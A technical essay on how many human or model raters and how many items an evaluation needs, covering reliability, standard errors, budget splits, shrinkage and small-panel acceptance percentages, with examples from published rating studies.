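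With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient (the reliability for ranking students) was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the models. A single human rater would need four tasks of each type to reach 0.80. Adding a third human rater barely raised the coefficient.

On the email task, differences between students had a variance of 0.504, and the tendency of particular students to do better on particular emails had a variance of 0.297. Adding raters cannot average out the second variance; only adding emails can. Even with infinitely many human raters, the reliability of scores based on one email would be $0.504/(0.504 + 0.297)$, or 0.63.

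A reliability coefficient also depends heavily on what the scores are meant to generalize to. For one human rater and one email, Song and colleagues found a reliability of 0.85 for ranking students on that email, but only 0.54 when they used the same ratings to rank students on emails in general. The reliability of the company's acceptance percentages would also drop if the company used them to judge its assistant in general instead of the 200 answers themselves.

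The models differed less in severity than the human raters did, but they were less reliable because they disagreed more about which students were better, and the coefficient for ranking ignores severity. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the best models because Song and colleagues treated seven systems, from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, as a sample from one population of AI raters. All seven systems are now old. The study was also small, with only two human raters, so the estimate of human severity had a single degree of freedom. Song and colleagues set some variance estimates to zero because they came out negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

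For the email task, one human rater and one model gave more reliable scores than one human rater and two models. The Spearman–Brown formula would rule this out because it assumes that added raters are as good as the existing ones. Here the models' scores were noisier than the human's, and because every rater had equal weight, the second model raised the models' share of the average from half to two thirds. A company that adds less careful raters to its panel could also make its average less reliable.

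### A standard error as a justification

Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026) justify using five raters in *SHOE* with a standard error rather than a reliability estimate. Their automated metric scores computer-vision systems that identify what people in images are doing with objects. It gives partial credit for close answers, such as "lean on couch" when the correct label is "sit on couch". To test the metric, they had five annotators rate the similarity of 500 pairs of such labels from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 4 (interchangeable). Ratings of the same pair had a standard deviation of about 0.761, so the standard error of an average of five was $0.761/\sqrt{5} = 0.34$. Noack and colleagues consider this small relative to the scale and conclude that five annotators are enough.

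Whether 0.34 is small depends on how much the pairs' scores differ, which the length of the scale does not determine. Here they differed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha between the annotators was 0.566, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of about 0.87 for the average of five annotators. But Noack and colleagues had deliberately chosen pairs from four levels of similarity, in roughly equal numbers. If the true scores had typically been only 0.3 points from their average, the same standard error would have meant a reliability of 0.44.

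Five annotators were enough for the study's main purpose, testing the metric over the whole collection. The metric's scores had a rank correlation of 0.799 with the average human ratings (95% interval 0.765 to 0.829). Errors in the averages probably make this correlation somewhat lower than it would be with a larger panel, but with 500 pairs they don't make it unstable. The averages can also separate very similar pairs from very different ones.

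The averages are much less useful as exact scores for single pairs. A standard error of 0.34 gives a 95% margin of about 0.67 points either way, so an average of 2 is compatible with a true score from 1.3 to 2.7. On the annotators' scale, 1 means "somewhat related but clearly distinct" and 3 means "very similar with subtle differences". Two pairs' averages have to differ by almost a full point before we can be confident which pair is more similar. The margin should be wider in the middle of the scale, where the annotators disagreed most. For the company's yes/no marks, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 18 percentage points on the acceptance rate for a single answer.

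The annotators also differed in strictness. One gave the most zeros and another gave the most fours, so how high the averages are depends partly on who was on the panel.

Noack and colleagues also report that their metric had 85.7% agreement with the average human rating, compared with 78.6% between pairs of annotators. An average of five ratings is easier to match than one annotator's rating, so this does not show that the metric judges similarity better than a person does. A fairer comparison would measure how well each annotator agrees with the average of the other four, and how well the metric agrees with those same averages.

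### When five unanimous people are enough

Linguists have made the best case for very small panels. They often build theories on whether one kind of sentence sounds more natural than another, and they traditionally relied on their own intuition to decide. Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, proposed a quick way to check these intuitions. A linguist who is already confident that one sentence type is better writes five pairs of sentences, each with one sentence of each type. Five people who don't know the theory each see a different pair and choose the sentence that sounds more natural. If all five choose as predicted, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that 91% of choices in a full experiment would go the same way, with a 95% interval from 75% to 100%.

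Five unanimous answers could not support this conclusion alone. By a standard method, they would show only that the true share is probably above 57%, and raising that limit above 75% would take 12 unanimous answers. The rest of the evidence comes from a large experiment in which Mahowald and colleagues took 100 contrasts between sentence types from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, wrote 12 sentence pairs for each, and collected choices from 201 people. People preferred the predicted type in 94 of the 100 contrasts, and in 81 it received more than 75% of the choices.

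They summarized these results as a prior, a statement of what one should expect before asking anyone about a new contrast. The best fit was a beta distribution with parameters 5.9 and 1.1, which is roughly like having already heard from six people who agree with the linguist and one who does not. Five more agreeing answers give an expected share of

$$\frac{5.9 + 5}{5.9 + 1.1 + 5} = 0.91.$$

Mahowald and colleagues tested the procedure by repeatedly drawing five answers per contrast from the full results. Each of the five came from a different person and concerned a different sentence pair. On average, 54 of the 100 contrasts produced unanimous answers. In the full experiment, the predicted type had won 92% of the choices for these contrasts, and only 0.2% of the contrasts went against the prediction. When a contrast truly had more than 90% support, five people were unanimous 77% of the time.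 These results are encouraging, but the test was not independent because the prior came from the same 100 contrasts.

The procedure works only under restrictive conditions, most of which Mahowald and colleagues state. The linguist must have good reason to expect a clear result, because the prior comes from claims that experts believed and journals published. If anyone disagrees, the linguist should run a larger experiment. Repeating the procedure until five people happen to agree would invalidate it. It is also not always easy to tell in advance which contrasts are clear. When five coders sorted the 100 contrasts into obvious and non-obvious, two coders agreed only 68% of the time on average. The choice of five people is partly a matter of judgment too, and an earlier draft of their paper recommended seven people and seven sentence pairs.

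The company could use a similar approach for some questions. Suppose its designers are sure that users prefer answers that begin with a short summary to answers that end with one. They could write both versions for five different prompts and ask five people to choose between them, one prompt each. A unanimous result would support the general claim, but the company would need its own record of how often its designers are right before it could attach a figure such as 91%.

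The same five votes would be weak evidence about any single prompt, since only one person saw each. The company's panel instead has five people judge every answer separately, with no second version to compare it with. No group of experts has already picked out the clear cases, and the 200 answers include borderline ones. A target of 60% or 80% means the raters disagreed.

Research on single sentences uses much larger panels. For *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, Juzek (2025) collected over 30 ratings on average for each of 1,000 sentences, though he accepts that very small samples can give robust results under certain circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 7, 42.6% of the sentences had an average rating between 2.5 and 5.5. If the company's answers resemble these sentences, a large share will fall in the middle range, where percentages from five raters are least precise.

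## Dividing a rating budget between items and raters

With money for 1,000 ratings, a company could have 1,000 answers rated once, 200 answers rated five times or 50 answers rated twenty times. Some researchers who have compared such splits recommend one rating per item, to cover as many items as possible, while others recommend more than ten. They disagree mostly because they want to estimate different things.

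### The overall acceptance rate

The company's five raters accepted 72% of the 200 answers overall. As an estimate of how the whole rater population would judge all of the assistant's answers, this figure depends on which answers and which raters the company happened to choose. When every rater marks every answer, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{NK}.$$

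The company's variance components were 0.04 for answers, 0.01 for rater severity and 0.15 for the remaining error. With 200 answers and 5 raters, the variance is

$$\frac{0.04}{200} + \frac{0.01}{5} + \frac{0.15}{1000} = 0.00020 + 0.00200 + 0.00015 = 0.00235,$$

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. Severity accounts for 85% of the variance, even though it was by far the smallest of the three components, because the company divides it by only 5.

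If the company doubles the number of answers to 400, the standard error falls only from 0.048 to 0.047. If it spends the same extra money on doubling the panel to 10 raters, the standard error falls to 0.036. With five raters, even an unlimited number of answers would leave the standard error at 0.045, because the error from the panel's average severity would remain.

The company could also keep 200 answers and five ratings per answer but find five new raters for each answer. Severity would then average out over 1,000 people, and the standard error would be 0.019. Few companies can recruit 1,000 raters, but a pool of 50 people who each mark 20 answers would lower the standard error to 0.023. The size of the pool therefore affects the standard error even when the number of ratings per answer stays the same.

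The table below gives standard errors, in percentage points, for the three ways of spending 1,000 ratings. The last column is the error in the acceptance percentage of a single answer.

| Split | Overall rate, same raters throughout | Overall rate, fresh raters for each answer | One answer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, 1 rating each | 10.1 | 1.4 | 40 |
| 200 answers, 5 ratings each | 4.8 | 1.9 | 18 |
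| 50 answers, 20 ratings each | 3.8 | 3.1 | 9 |

If each rating comes from a different person, one rating per answer gives the best estimate of the overall acceptance rate, because each new answer also adds a new rater. One rating per answer is the worst split if the same person rates all 1,000 answers, because that person's severity affects every rating. If the company wants to estimate a particular answer's acceptance rate, only more ratings of that answer help.

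For a crossed design with a total budget of $B$ ratings, the standard error of the overall rate is smallest at

$$K = \sqrt{B \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}},$$

which is about 16 raters and 63 answers for the company. This is a rough guide at best, since the wide interval for the severity variance, 0.003 to 0.09, gives a best panel of anywhere from 9 to 47 raters.

### The case for more items

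The best experimental evidence for collecting one rating per item comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents, from 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three translators rated every system's version of each document. Riley and colleagues sampled from these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and measured how often a repeat study would preserve the direction of every significant difference in the first. Results were consistently more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated each of half as many documents.

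Suppose the true gap between two systems varies from document to document with variance $d$, and each rating of the gap adds an independent error with variance $e$. The average over $n$ documents, each rated once, has variance $(d + e)/n$. The average over $n/2$ documents, each rated twice, has variance $(2d + e)/n$. The rating error contributes $e/n$ in both designs, but rating each document once covers twice as many documents, which halves the contribution from $d$. As long as the errors are independent, single ratings are therefore better whenever the gap varies between documents.

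The translators' rankings fit this explanation, since much of their disagreement on single documents canceled out over many. When two translators ranked the Chinese systems on a single document, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). Over all the documents they shared, the average was 0.85. For German, the figures were 0.40 and 0.69.

Single ratings worked best when the same translator rated every system's version of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without this rule. A strict translator then lowers every system's scores instead of only those of the system she happened to rate. The company can do the same when it compares two versions of its assistant, by giving both answers to a prompt to the same rater.

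Riley and colleagues studied trained experts and had only three ratings per item, so their advice may not hold for less careful raters. They also looked only at how systems ranked, not at how good each one was.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Don't Label Twice*. They studied how to use a fixed budget of imperfect human labels to find the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers. They assumed that each item has one correct answer and that labels are independent and right more often than not. Under those conditions, collecting one label for each of many items is better than taking majority votes on fewer items.

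Suppose the company wants to choose between two automated evaluators. They disagree on 30% of answers, and the better evaluator is right in 60% of those cases. Each human label is right 80% of the time. If 1,000 answers are labeled once each, the evaluators disagree on about 300 of them, and the better one comes out ahead about 98% of the time. If 200 answers are labeled five times each, the majority labels are right 94% of the time, but the evaluators disagree on only about 60 answers. The better one then comes out ahead about 90% of the time, because the more accurate labels don't make up for the smaller number of answers.

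The assumption of one correct answer suits factual questions better than judgments of acceptability. If 60% of the rater population would accept an answer, a rater who rejects it has not made a mistake. The assumption of independent labels also fails if raters share an error. In that case, collecting more labels, whether by adding items or raters, would favor an evaluator that makes the same error.

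These arguments also rest on the assumption that new items are free. That is nearly true for the company, whose assistant can write another answer in seconds, but not for investment banking tasks that specialists have to build by hand. If each item cost as much to make as six ratings, it would be worth collecting about five ratings per item, given the company's variance components and fresh raters.

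### The case for more raters

Researchers who want to compare a model's output with the whole spread of human opinion give the opposite advice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used a simulator because no public dataset had enough ratings per item to test the question directly. They fitted it to real datasets, including social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. For each of $N$ items, it generates $K$ human ratings, $K$ responses from model A, which matches the human distribution exactly, and $K$ responses from model B, which has some added distortion. Since A is better by design, a good test set should show a significant difference, meaning one that would appear less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

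Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. One metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human rating. It needed at least 25 ratings per item even with 1,000 items, or 25,000 ratings in total. But when Homan and colleagues counted the items on which one model came closer to the human mean than the other, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item, because a slightly more precise mean seldom changes which model is closer.

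Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulator to ratings in categories, such as toxic or not toxic. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 500 ratings per item. They fitted the simulator to five sets of ratings:

- the toxicity comments
- DICES, which has 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people
- D3code, which has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries
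- answers to two questions about job-related tweets, one on the tweet's point of view and one on job changes

Two of their metrics show the conflict most clearly. Majority-vote accuracy counts how often the most common human rating of an item matches the model's most common response. Total variation compares the full distributions of responses, so a model that answers "toxic" 60% of the time on an item scores worse against a panel where 90% of the ratings are "toxic" than against one where 65% are. The table gives the smallest budget sufficient to detect the difference when model B's responses contained 30% noise, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

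| Ratings | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

With accuracy as the metric, adding items worked better than adding raters per item on four of the five datasets. The exception had 12 categories, where a single rating may be a poor guide to the most common answer. With total variation, adding raters worked better on all five. The preprint and the version published in 2026 both conclude that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough on at least one metric for every dataset, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for general readers, Korn and Welty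 (2026) say that the customary one to five raters are often insufficient and that a poor split can give unreliable conclusions even with a larger budget.

In the table, the best number of ratings per item depends on the metric, so the results don't support a general rule of using more than ten raters. For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were usually best. For total variation, the best designs had very few items, with 140 ratings on each of seven items for a budget of 1,000 and 240 ratings on a single item for a budget of 250. These designs succeed in the simulator because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real assistant may be excellent on most prompts but bad on a few kinds, such as questions about drug doses, and a sample of seven prompts would probably miss them.

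More ratings per item also help in these simulations because the models give as many responses per item as the people do, so a larger $K$ gives a more precise estimate of each model's response distribution. An evaluator that directly predicts "70% would accept this" has no such sampling error in its output. It would probably benefit less from a larger $K$, although errors in the human percentages would remain.

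The results for total variation were also less one-sided than the table suggests. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, with less noise in model B and a budget of 2,500 ratings, A scored better than B about as often with one rating on each of 2,500 items (86% of the time) as with 250 on each of 10 (87%), but less often with five on each of 500 (78%). On majority-vote accuracy, the share of the time A scored better fell steadily, from 86% with one rating per item to 70% with five and 41% with a hundred.

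### What the company wants to estimate

The evidence for more items comes from studies that average over items to decide which system is better, so errors on different items can offset each other. The evidence for more raters comes from metrics that compare two distributions item by item and count an error the same in either direction. If the true acceptance rate for an answer is 60%, five ratings can put it at 40% or 80%. An evaluator that correctly predicted 60% would then appear to be off by 20 points in either case, and these errors would not cancel across items.

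Translation research is divided in the same way. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item to rank translation systems, but they also cite Graham and colleagues (2015), who concluded that crowdworkers' scores correlate well with ground-truth scores only with at least 15 ratings per item.

To learn which version of its assistant people prefer, the company should collect one rating for each of many prompts, from a large pool of raters. To learn whether an evaluator can identify answers that 60% of people would accept, it needs many ratings per answer, but should still include enough answers to cover the kinds of requests its users make.

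### When the same raters judge many items

Homan and colleagues assumed that ratings of different items are independent, as if each person in a large crowd rated at most one item. They acknowledged this limitation, which also applies to *Forest vs Tree*. Most real raters judge many items and bring the same severity and tastes to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) examined how this changes the trade-off.

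The researchers built test sets by resampling real ratings. For DICES, where all 123 people rated all 350 conversations, they either drew a new group of raters for each conversation, which breaks the link between a person's ratings of different conversations, or drew one group and used its ratings of every conversation. They then added random errors to a copy of the ratings to create a worse model and checked how often they could detect that it was worse.

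When the raters stayed the same across conversations instead of changing for each one, the best number of ratings per item for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100. Pandita and colleagues tried no more than 100, so the true optimum may be higher. The smallest sufficient budget stayed at 1,000 ratings only because the gap between the models was large. With a smaller gap, it rose from 1,000 to 2,500. For majority-vote accuracy with the smaller gap, 25,000 ratings were enough when the raters changed for each conversation, but 50,000 were not enough when they stayed the same.

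The toxicity ratings came from groups of people who each labeled a batch of 20 comments, which is common in crowdsourcing. When Pandita and colleagues kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. One rating per item was still best for accuracy, while the best number for mean absolute error rose from 9 to 20. Keeping raters consistent across items therefore favored more raters per item mainly for metrics that use the whole distribution. These optima are approximate because the researchers tested only a few budgets and, above 10 ratings per item, moved in steps of about 20.

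### A ceiling that more items cannot raise

When the same raters score both systems, differences in how harshly they score cancel out, but a rater's preference for one system does not. Suppose one rater dislikes the chatty style of the company's new assistant. She will mark it down on prompt after prompt, so adding a thousand more prompts will not average out her dislike.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* measures this effect with about 350,000 verdicts by language-model judges on AI systems' answers. Write $\sigma^2_s$ for the variance in true quality between systems and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ for the system-by-judge variance, which comes from judges favoring different systems. With $J$ judges and an unlimited number of items, the reliability of the systems' average scores approaches

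$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}/J}.$$

The number of items does not appear in this formula, so more items cannot raise the ceiling.

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones. The nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, so 0.80 better reflects current practice. On the other three sets of items, the six current judges had ceilings of 0.83 to 0.93. The number of items still matters below the ceiling. With a budget of 1,080 verdicts on MT-Bench, comparisons between systems were most precise with 108 items and 10 judges.

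The ceiling also depends on what judges are asked to do. It rose to 0.986 when they chose the better of two answers instead of scoring one answer at a time, so a single judge was nearly enough. However, that comparison used only 11 systems, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Companies that use paired comparisons should therefore show each pair in both orders.

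Human raters also face this ceiling, and it may be lower for them than for language-model judges. On an older set of news summaries, the system-by-rater variance among experts was 0.34 times the variance between systems. This gives a single expert a ceiling of about 0.75 and a panel of five a ceiling of about 0.94. The language-model judges had a ratio of 0.07 to 0.13, though this dated task may have been unusually easy for them. The human ratio comes from three experts, so even if it is accurate, it is an uncertain guide to other panels.

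### Ratings for training

The studies so far concern evaluation sets, which are used to detect differences between systems, so their thresholds, such as 25 ratings per item, do not carry over to training. *Forest vs Tree* makes the reverse point, tracing the convention of three to five labels per item to research on training data rather than evaluation.

If the raters on a panel are all strict, an evaluator trained on their ratings will be strict too, however many answers they mark. Random errors, however, can average out, because a model learns from many similar items at once. For example, correct marks on some short summaries can offset wrong marks on others, even if each summary has only one rating. This favors rating more items over collecting more ratings per item, at least while most marks are right.

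Researchers have debated this trade-off for nearly two decades. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied when additional noisy labels for the same training examples improve a model, assuming that each example has one correct label. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) argued that new examples with one label each are usually more valuable than additional labels for existing examples. Homan and colleagues cite both studies and note that the argument for new examples applies to training data.

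Noisy labels can reverse that advice. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of label noise to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, collecting more labels for existing images became more important than adding new images, because too many wrong labels made the classifier worse. However, digits have correct answers and the noise was artificial, so the noise level at which extra labels become more useful than new items may differ for acceptability ratings.

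A company can also give some items more ratings than others. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced 5,000 examples that had one label each with 500 that had ten each, which kept the total number of labels fixed. They trained the model first on the examples with one label and then on those with ten.

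On one of their two test sets, the model's predicted distribution moved much closer to that of 100 human raters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they match, fell from 0.799 to 0.180. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 69.1% when measured against the majority label of the 100 raters, but fell from 67.0% to 64.6% when measured against the original majority labels from five raters. On the other test set, accuracy rose by both measures.

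The comparison probably overstates the benefit of repeated labels. Zhang and colleagues took the 500 examples from the same later round of labeling as the test examples, while the single labels came from the original datasets. The last examples and ratings used to train the model were therefore similar to those in the test, which may explain some of the improvement. A fairer test would compare ten labels per example with one label per example, using labels from the same later round for both.

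## What an acceptance percentage from a few raters can show

With five raters, a single answer's acceptance percentage can only be a multiple of 20, so no panel of five can give the right percentage for an answer that 70% of the rater population would accept.

### The error in one percentage

Suppose a share $p$ of the rater population would accept an answer, and the company picks $K$ raters at random. The chance that exactly $s$ of them accept it is

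$$\binom{K}{s}\,p^s(1-p)^{K-s}.$$

For three answers with different true acceptance rates, panels of five would vote as follows.

| Raters who accept | True rate 60% | True rate 80% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 41% | 33% |
| 3 of 5 | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| 2 or fewer | 32% | 6% | 1% |

About a third of five-person panels (0.328) would accept the 80% answer unanimously, even though one person in five objects to it. The 60% answer would lose the majority vote in 32% of five-person panels and 35% of three-person panels, so two extra raters hardly help with an answer this close to an even split. The company would need about 65 raters to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 5%.

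The usual 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, breaks down with so few raters. For four acceptances out of five it runs from 45% to 115%, and for five out of five it has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated yes/no results. Even with 100 results, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favors for small yes/no samples. For an observed share $\hat p$, the Wilson interval is

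$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K} + \frac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{K}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

If four out of five raters accept, the interval for the true acceptance rate is 38% to 96%. It is 23% to 88% for three out of five and 57% to 100% for five out of five, so a true rate of 70% is compatible with all three results. The interval narrows to 58% to 92% with 16 acceptances out of 20, and to 71% to 87% with 80 out of 100. These intervals account only for chance in picking raters at random, so they don't cover the error from using a panel of like-minded colleagues.

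### Shrinking percentages toward the average

These errors also make the 200 percentages vary more, so the answers look more different from one another than they are. The company's true acceptance rates had a variance of 0.04, and estimating each one from five raters adds an error variance of $0.15/5 = 0.03$. The observed percentages therefore have a variance of 0.07, or a standard deviation of 26 percentage points instead of 20.

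The most extreme percentages are the most misleading. An answer at 100% may have had good luck with its raters, but it can't have had bad luck, so its true rate is probably lower. The company can correct for this by moving each percentage toward the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If $m$ is the overall average and $a_i$ the answer's own percentage, the best linear estimate of its true rate is

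$$\hat t_i = m + \frac{0.04}{0.07}\,(a_i - m).$$

An answer at 100% gets an estimate of $72 + 0.57 \times 28$, or 88%. Answers at 80% move down to 77%, and those at 0% move up to 31%.

The beta-binomial model arrives at nearly the same estimates in a different way. It assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that each panel's votes are random draws given the answer's true rate. A mean of 0.72 and a variance of 0.04 require $\alpha = 2.9$ and $\beta = 1.1$. After $s$ acceptances from $K$ raters, the expected true rate is

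$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + K}.$$

The parameters act like earlier votes, as in the prior of Mahowald and colleagues. Here they are equivalent to about three acceptances and one rejection. If all five raters accept an answer, its estimated acceptance rate is $7.9/9.04$, or 87%. This is slightly below the linear estimate because the simple beta-binomial model treats differences in rater severity as ordinary random error. Under this model, there is a 95% probability that the true acceptance rate of a unanimously accepted answer is between about 61% and 99%.

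In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used 18 baseball players' batting averages (hits divided by times at bat) after 45 times at bat to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. Shrinking the early averages most of the way toward the group's mean reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

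Shrinkage can also make an individual estimate worse. Roberto Clemente was already known as an exceptional hitter, and his early average was .400. Shrinkage reduced it to .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. When Efron and Morris limited how far any one estimate could move, his estimate became .334 and the total error fell a little further. If the company's raters accept medical answers much less often than other answers, it has a similar problem and should shrink each medical answer's percentage toward the average for medical answers.

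If all answers have the same number of raters, shrinking their acceptance percentages toward one average leaves their order unchanged. With unequal numbers, the order can change. For example, the beta-binomial model estimates 84% for an answer that 3 of 3 raters accept and 91% for one that 19 of 20 accept. Efron and Morris found the same effect in infection rates from 36 cities in El Salvador. The lowest rate, 67% below what they expected for the city's age mix, was one of the least precise, and shrinkage brought it to 14% below. A city with much more precise data moved only from 30% below to 23% below and became the lowest.

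Shrinkage reduces the random error in individual percentages by moving them toward the average. It can't correct for a panel that is too strict on everything, because the average is then too low as well.

### Choosing the winners

Luck matters most when the company picks out its best answers. Under the beta-binomial model, about 65 of the 200 answers would get five acceptances. The company might use these as examples of perfect answers, but a new panel would accept them only about 87% of the time. The four baseball players with the highest early averages declined in the same way, from .400, .378, .356 and .333 to .346, .298, .276 and .222 over the rest of the season. The three players with the lowest early averages all improved.

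Picking the best of several systems has the same effect. Suppose the company tests ten versions of its assistant on 50 answers each, with a different person rating each answer, and every version has a true acceptance rate of 72%. Each version's score has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, and the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The company would probably report an acceptance rate of about 82% for its best version. It can avoid this by using one set of ratings to choose the best version and another, from new answers and new raters, to estimate that version's acceptance rate.

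### Small panels against 100 raters

Researchers can check small panels against a large one with ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 ratings per item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected these ratings for 4,645 items from three older datasets (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, 2020). In two of them, SNLI and MNLI, each item has a context and a statement, and raters decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the third, αNLI, raters see the beginning and end of a story and choose the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between.

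| Source of items | Original labels per item | New majority differed from original label | Second group of 100 differed from first |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1 | 10.6% | 3% |
| SNLI | 5, of which 3 agreed | 25.0% | 6% |
| MNLI | 5, of which 3 agreed | 31.8% | 14% |

Nie and colleagues chose only SNLI and MNLI items on which just three of the five original raters had agreed, so these items are unusually hard. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets of about 10,000 items. These are minimums, since some labels with four or five votes would probably have changed too. The higher figures still apply to 3–2 splits. Under the beta-binomial model, about 63 of the company's 200 answers would be split this way.

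The last column comes from 200 items per dataset that a separate group of 100 people also rated. Some items have no stable majority. For example, 50 people answered "definitely correct" and 50 answered "neither" when asked whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". A larger panel would show that opinion on such an item is evenly divided, but it wouldn't settle the item.

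Some majority labels reverse by a wide margin. In one SNLI item, raters judged whether a woman described as wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music. Three of the original five raters said "definitely correct", but 93 of the 100 new raters said "neither". If only 7% of people would choose "definitely correct", at least three out of five would do so about 3 times in 1,000. Some such flukes are likely among 10,000 items, and a search for 3–2 splits will find them. But the new raters may also have been more careful. About 40% of applicants for this task failed a qualification test, and Nie and colleagues kept checking those who passed. The changes therefore reflect a different selection of raters as well as a larger number.

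*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports similar reversals on a task in which people judge whether a statement follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had one original label, and the researchers collected five new votes per item. The new majority label matched 83% of the original "contradicts" labels, 71% of the "neither" labels and 69% of the "follows" labels. Most changes were to or from "neither", and few were between "follows" and "contradicts". The company's yes/no question has no middle category, so a borderline answer can only switch between acceptance and rejection.

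### What a figure of 60% can mean

Even if the company knew that exactly 60% of the rater population would accept an answer, it wouldn't know why the other 40% object. Some raters may always accept technical explanations while others always reject them. Or everyone may find the answer borderline and accept it on some days but not others. The question may also be unclear, as with the "quick summary" that runs to a full page.

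*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on evaluators that predict how people's preferences are distributed, gives a way to separate the first two cases. Let $p_h$ be the probability that person $h$ accepts the answer. The true acceptance rate $p$ is the average of $p_h$ over the population. With two camps, $p_h$ is 1 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. If everyone is undecided, $p_h$ may be 0.6 for each person. In both cases a randomly chosen rater accepts the answer with probability 0.6, and the percentage from a panel of $K$ raters has variance $p(1-p)/K$. One mark from each rater therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

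The company could ask the same people again a few weeks later. Members of the two camps would repeat their marks, apart from slips, while undecided raters would repeat them only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). An unclear question could also look like two camps, because each rater may interpret it the same way both times. To check, the company could ask separately whether the summary is correct and whether it is short enough. If the raters agree on both, the wording caused the original disagreement.

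A small panel may miss a whole group of raters. If a group makes up 20% of the rater population, 33% of randomly chosen five-person panels will contain none of its members. For a group of 10%, the figure is 59%. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for separating careless ratings from real differences between groups. In simulations, the method needed more ratings per item to recover the opinions of smaller groups. Majority votes can also hide the views of a group that does take part. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined labels for emotions in text and found that the majority label for "disgust" agreed poorly (kappa below 0.3) with 27 of the 82 raters.

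Longer scales give more information about camps. Suppose 100 people rate an answer from 1 to 5, and the company counts 4 and 5 as acceptance. Both of these patterns give 60%:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 35 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Mostly lukewarm | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 20 |

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) measures polarization as the height of a second peak above the ratings between it and the main peak, divided by the main peak's height. In the first row, the peak at 1 is 30 ratings higher than its neighbor and the main peak has 50 ratings, so polarization is 0.6. The second row has only one peak, so its polarization is 0. The company's yes/no marks have no ratings in between, so this measure can't detect polarization in them.

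Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also examined how many raters the measure needs. They repeatedly drew panels of different sizes from four sets of toxicity and safety ratings and recorded how much the estimated polarization varied. Precision improved quickly at first, but only slightly after about 20 raters per item, and some variation remained even with far more. The evidence for larger panels comes only from the DICES chatbot conversations, most of which weren't polarized, so they can't tell whether the result generalizes. They also estimated average polarization across a dataset, which is easier than measuring it for one item.

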